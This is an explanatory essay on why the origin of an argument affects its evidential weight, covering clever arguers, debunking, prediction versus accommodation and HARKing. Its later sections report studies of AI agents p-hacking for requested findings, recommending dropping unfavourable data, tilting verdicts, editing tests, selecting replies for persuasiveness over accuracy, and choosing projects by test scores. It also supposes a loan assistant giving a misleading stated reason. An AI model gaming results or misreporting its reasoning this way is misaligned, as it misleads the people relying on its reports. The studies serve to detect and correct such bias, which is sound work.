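People also use a justification to predict later decisions, so its origin matters even to readers who can judge the evidence perfectly. Suppose the bank wants to know how its loan assistant will treat two new applicants. One has few debts but lives in the district where many borrowers defaulted. The other lives elsewhere but has the same heavy debts as the applicant the assistant refused. Going by the refusal letter, the bank would expect the assistant to approve the first and refuse the second. If the assistant actually decides by address, it may do the opposite, and a lending expert who found the letter entirely convincing could be wrong about both.

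The refused applicant has even more at stake. Someone who believes the letter may spend a year paying off debts, apply again, and be refused again. If the address is a proxy for race, the applicant may also have a legal complaint without knowing it. Duede quotes the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who argues that people affected by opaque systems need transparency as much as the scientists who use them do. Courts do not always require such transparency. In *Whren v. United States*, for example, the Supreme Court declined to consider the officers' motives for an otherwise lawful traffic stop.

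The bank could solve part of this problem by having a loan officer who sees the applicant's finances but not the address decide the case from scratch. If the officer refused the loan because of the applicant's debts, a letter giving that reason would accurately describe the officer's decision. The bank still wouldn't know how the assistant would treat other applicants.

A defender of indifference could reply that the bank and the applicant are asking why the assistant refused, which is a different question from whether the applicant is a poor risk. The original letter claims that the applicant is a poor risk and that the assistant refused for that reason. The debt figures support the claim about risk equally well whenever the assistant found them, but they are not evidence of why it refused. Someone would have to investigate that separately.

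This reply is correct, but it applies only to whether a conclusion is right and does not support a claim about how anyone reached it. The bank could stay within that limit by dropping the word "because" and writing only that the figures show a high risk of default. The applicant could then see that the letter did not explain the assistant's decision, and could ask what did.

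## When the way evidence was gathered changes its weight

A refusal letter can mislead a reader about the applicant's finances even without the word "because". Suppose the loan assistant decides to refuse, then searches a file of 60 entries only for bad signs. It would find three for almost any applicant, so three unfavourable figures, even if true, are poor evidence that this applicant is a worse risk than most.

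### The inquirer and the advocate

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Someone then looks into it with an open mind. This inquirer would report an argument for the claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. If the inquirer does report one, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the reader's new probability:

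(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

An advocate has to argue for the claim whatever the facts are, and so keeps searching until something turns up. Suppose the advocate finds a supporting argument 98 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 95 per cent of the time if it is false:

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

Even if the two arguments are identical word for word, the inquirer would rarely have offered one if the claim were false, whereas the advocate nearly always would have. An advocate's failure to find an argument is more informative than finding one, because it happens 2 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 5 per cent if it is false. After such a failure, the reader's probability that the claim is true should fall to about 29 per cent.

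Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and blogger, illustrated the difference in *The Bottom Line* (2007). One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and various signs, such as a blue stamp, suggest which. An arguer offers to work for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B does. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B. Yudkowsky points out that these signs can't make the conclusion more likely to be right, because the arguer had already written it. The conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. Someone who lists all the signs before writing an estimate would have written a different estimate if the signs had been different.

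The blue stamp is evidence no matter who mentions it, so a listener who had not noticed it has learned something, but should allow for the signs the arguer left out. In *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023), the blogger dkl9 adds that there are many false claims for which an arguer with ordinary resources cannot make a convincing case, so a convincing case is some evidence. Yudkowsky seems to accept this in the discussion below *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), a follow-up post. He says that a listener should grow more confident while the arguer keeps producing points, then much less confident when the arguer stops, because stopping rules out further points.

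### When the reader can check everything

These calculations assume that the reader learns that a supporting argument exists but cannot judge how good it is. A reader may be able to check a mathematical proof, however, and nobody can find a valid proof of a false claim, however long they search. The probability of finding one if the claim is false is therefore zero for both the advocate and the inquirer. A reader who has checked the proof can be certain of the result whichever of them found it, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

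Most arguments fall between these extremes. A reader may be able to check every statement in an argument but not what its author left out. A credit analyst who has only the refusal letter needs to know how the assistant picked its three figures, but an analyst who has read and understood all 60 entries in the file does not, because the other 57 show whether the three are typical.

### Debunking a belief by its origin

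Yudkowsky warned readers not to use his argument to dismiss conclusions they dislike. He gave the example that if the world's cleverest arguer points out that the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

Philosophers discuss a more careful way of using a belief's history against it, called a genealogical debunking argument. One example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford and accepted a distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is. He noticed that philosophers trained at Oxford in his day tended to accept this distinction, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. A debunker could argue:

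1. Cohen accepts the distinction because he studied at Oxford.
2. Studying at Oxford would have led him to accept it whether or not it was sound.
3. Anyone who learns that a belief has such a cause, and has no independent support for the belief, should become less confident of it.
4. Cohen has no independent support for the distinction.
5. Therefore Cohen should become less confident of it.

The argument avoids the genetic fallacy because it does not conclude that the distinction is unsound. But the second premise is hard to establish. Oxford may have taught the distinction because its philosophers had good arguments for it, and would have stopped if somebody had refuted them. Cohen could also deny the fourth premise by giving those arguments. A debunker might reply that Oxford taught him to find them convincing. But everyone learned their standards of argument somewhere, so this reply would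 cast doubt on nearly every belief, including the debunker's own.

In *You Just Believe That Because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White doubts that the causes of a belief have any special power to undermine it. Cohen's case seems to support him. Cohen should worry because able philosophers at Harvard knew the same arguments and disagreed, and he could have learned of their disagreement without asking where his own view came from.

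How a belief was formed still matters when it shows how often that process goes wrong. If a bank discovers that its assistant can produce three good reasons for refusing any applicant, it has learned roughly how often such reasons would appear for applicants who are likely to repay. The bank should then give the reasons less weight, unless someone has checked the whole file.

### Prediction and accommodation

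Scientists face a similar question when a theory fits the data. A theory predicts a result if scientists worked it out without using that result, and accommodates the result if they built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a long debate over whether predicted results support a theory more strongly than accommodated ones.

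Patrick Maher uses an example to argue for the value of prediction. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, writes down the apparently random results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. Anyone can copy down results, but the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2⁹⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method.

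Real theories are seldom so simple, and philosophers have proposed several reasons to be wary of accommodation. One, from Peter Lipton, is that scientists may fudge a theory to make it fit results they already have. Chemists once thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some materials gained weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Scientists cannot fudge a theory to fit a result they did not use in building it.

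White compares a theorist to an archer. If a scientist designed a theory to fit the data, the design explains the fit. If not, the fit suggests that the scientist's methods are good at hitting the truth. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober worry about overfitting. Data contain random errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit those errors along with the underlying pattern, which makes its predictions worse.

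Opponents hold that only the relation between theory and evidence counts, and that this relation is the same whichever came first. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds explain any additional support the theory has. More recently, John Worrall has denied in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that the order matters in itself.

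Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the extreme view that data never support a hypothesis built to fit them. Suppose someone draws 1,000 tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 300 are black. They conclude that about 30 per cent of the urn's tickets are black. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built from them. Building a hypothesis from data is therefore not always advocacy. If the true share were 60 per cent, the same method would almost certainly have led to a figure near 60.

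Hitchcock and Sober's own answer depends on what the reader knows. They use a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity:

score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Readers who can calculate this score for two rival theories learn nothing more from knowing which scientist predicted the data and which accommodated them. For readers who cannot, a record of successful predictions is evidence that a theory is not overfitted. White thinks prediction keeps some value even for fully informed scientists, because they cannot be completely sure how reliable their own methods are.

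### Hypotheses written after the results

In *HARKing* (1998), the psychologist Norbert Kerr named one kind of disguised accommodation. The title is short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", which researchers do when they form a hypothesis from their results and write it up as though they had held it from the start. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Mark Rubin explains the idea with a Texan who shoots at a barn, paints targets around the bullet holes, and tells his friends he is a good shot.

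Suppose a study measures 20 independent outcomes of a treatment that does nothing. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. The probability that at least one of the 20 outcomes passes this test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the researchers report only one that passes and say they predicted it, readers will think the risk of a false alarm was 5 per cent.

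The harm here comes from hiding the other 19 tests, but a researcher can form a hypothesis late without hiding any. Rubin reviewed twelve harms that Kerr had attributed to HARKing, found the case for them weak, and concluded that it was too early to blame the practice for science's low replication rates. Aydin Mohseni's paper *HARKing* sets out conditions under which the practice makes findings more reliable and others under which it makes them less reliable.

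The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data. The Embassy of Good Science's *Data driven hypotheses without disclosure (‘HARKing’)* recommends it because replication can expose the problem only after the damage is done. Two comparisons suggest that preregistration makes a large difference. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large US trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish before the results exist. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered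 reports.

Neither comparison was an experiment. Better standard care may have made it harder for later heart treatments to show a benefit, and psychologists may choose registered reports for riskier ideas. Registered reports also stop journals from rejecting studies because of disappointing results, so preregistration may not explain all of the difference.

### Agents asked for a compelling finding

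AI agents can now carry out the whole search for a significant result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested such searches on simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the follow-up date and the group of participants. Four leading agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54 per cent and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88 per cent.

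These rates are real examples of the advocate's 95 per cent. If a reader starts at even odds that the programme does anything, a significant result reported by GPT-6.1-Sol should raise that probability only to 1 / (1 + 0.88), or about 53 per cent, even if the model always found one when the programme worked. A significant result from a single test fixed in advance could raise it to 95 per cent. However, the request invited a search, so the rates do not show what agents do when given one precise hypothesis.

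Unlike a human researcher, an agent can repeat the work with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct a reported result. They run the agent again on many random parts of the data and calculate

λ = P(agent chooses the analysis | it looks at least as favourable as before) / P(agent chooses the analysis)

The correction multiplies the reported *p*-value (the probability of a result at least that strong by chance) by λ. If the agent would choose the same analysis however the results looked, λ is 1 and the *p*-value stays the same. With a λ of 2.4, a *p*-value of 0.03 becomes 0.072, which is no longer significant. In simulations, this reduced the rate of false findings to close to 5 per cent. The agents' own corrections for multiple tests did not solve the problem, because the agents had also chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

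The method works only if the agent picks the same analysis often enough to measure, which is unlikely after a request such as "find me something interesting". It also assumes that nobody changes the request after seeing results, but some people do. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company whose staff used an agent to analyse tests of product changes. Some asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect, or whether there was a valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. The agent sometimes recommended dropping unfavourable days. The company now audits completed sessions for such requests.

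An agent can also favour a conclusion without changing the numbers much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to select the defensible analysis that best matched a hypothesis. The estimates barely moved, but one agent's verdict changed to support the hypothesis. A reader could correct for that by ignoring the verdict and looking at the estimates. Correcting for bias is harder when the agent has searched through many analyses and shown only one.

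### Showing the most persuasive of many answers

A developer can turn a model into an advocate without asking it to argue for anything. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same question, and software shows the user the highest-scoring one. If the answers are scored on how convincing they sound, the user sees the result of a search for a convincing argument.

Suppose, as with the open inquirer, that each attempt to defend a claim produces a convincing argument 80 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 20 per cent if it is false. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2^N for a true claim and 1 − 0.8^N for a false one. The last column shows how far a convincing argument should move a reader who starts at even odds and knows the number of attempts.

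| Attempts | Convincing argument if true | Convincing argument if false | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| 12 | Over 99.9% | 93.1% | 51.8% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 98.8% | 50.3% |

A reader who sees one argument and assumes there was one attempt will still put the probability at 80 per cent. Answers from the same model tend to resemble each other, so the probability would fall more slowly than in the table.

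*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of selection on people. In three experiments, almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. For some conversations, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. At every turn in those conversations, the chatbot produced at least 12 replies, or 20 in a later experiment, and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

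The software selected replies for persuasiveness, and nothing in the procedure kept them accurate. With open models from Meta, selection shifted opinions by a further 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The selected replies from these models also contained more factual claims. Falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information made it no more convincing. With leading commercial models, the average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and left the software less to choose from.

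AI judges are also easily swayed by explanations written to support a given answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models questions about images, each with a proposed answer. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 per cent of the wrong answers and 23.3 per cent of the right ones. With a plausible explanation, they rejected 29.7 and 12.6 per cent. They had become more willing to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong, although two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. A model can write a plausible explanation for a right or a wrong answer, so the presence of one should have carried very little weight.

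Selection is much safer when software can test the answers. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) examines coding agents that choose among several candidate steps as they work. An AI judge found cheating, such as editing the tests or copying the solution, in 17 of 2,300 attempts that passed, and selection did not make cheating significantly more common. Discarding other versions does not change whether a program does what its tests require, although weak tests may miss faults.

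Test scores can mislead too, if a system uses them to choose what to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo and colleagues, 2025) gave two AI research systems five projects to choose from. The researchers then reversed the projects' final test scores, so that the project with the worst training and validation results appeared to have the best test result. One system, The AI Scientist v2, had never chosen that project before the change, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. A final test is supposed to show how a method will perform on new data, and it cannot do that fairly once a system has used it to choose a project.

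The same researchers asked an AI auditor to identify projects with this kind of selection. It was right 53.5 per cent of the time when given only the finished paper, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 70 per cent of the time. In the logs it could see the discarded attempts, which a reader needs to know about to judge how much weight to give the reported one.
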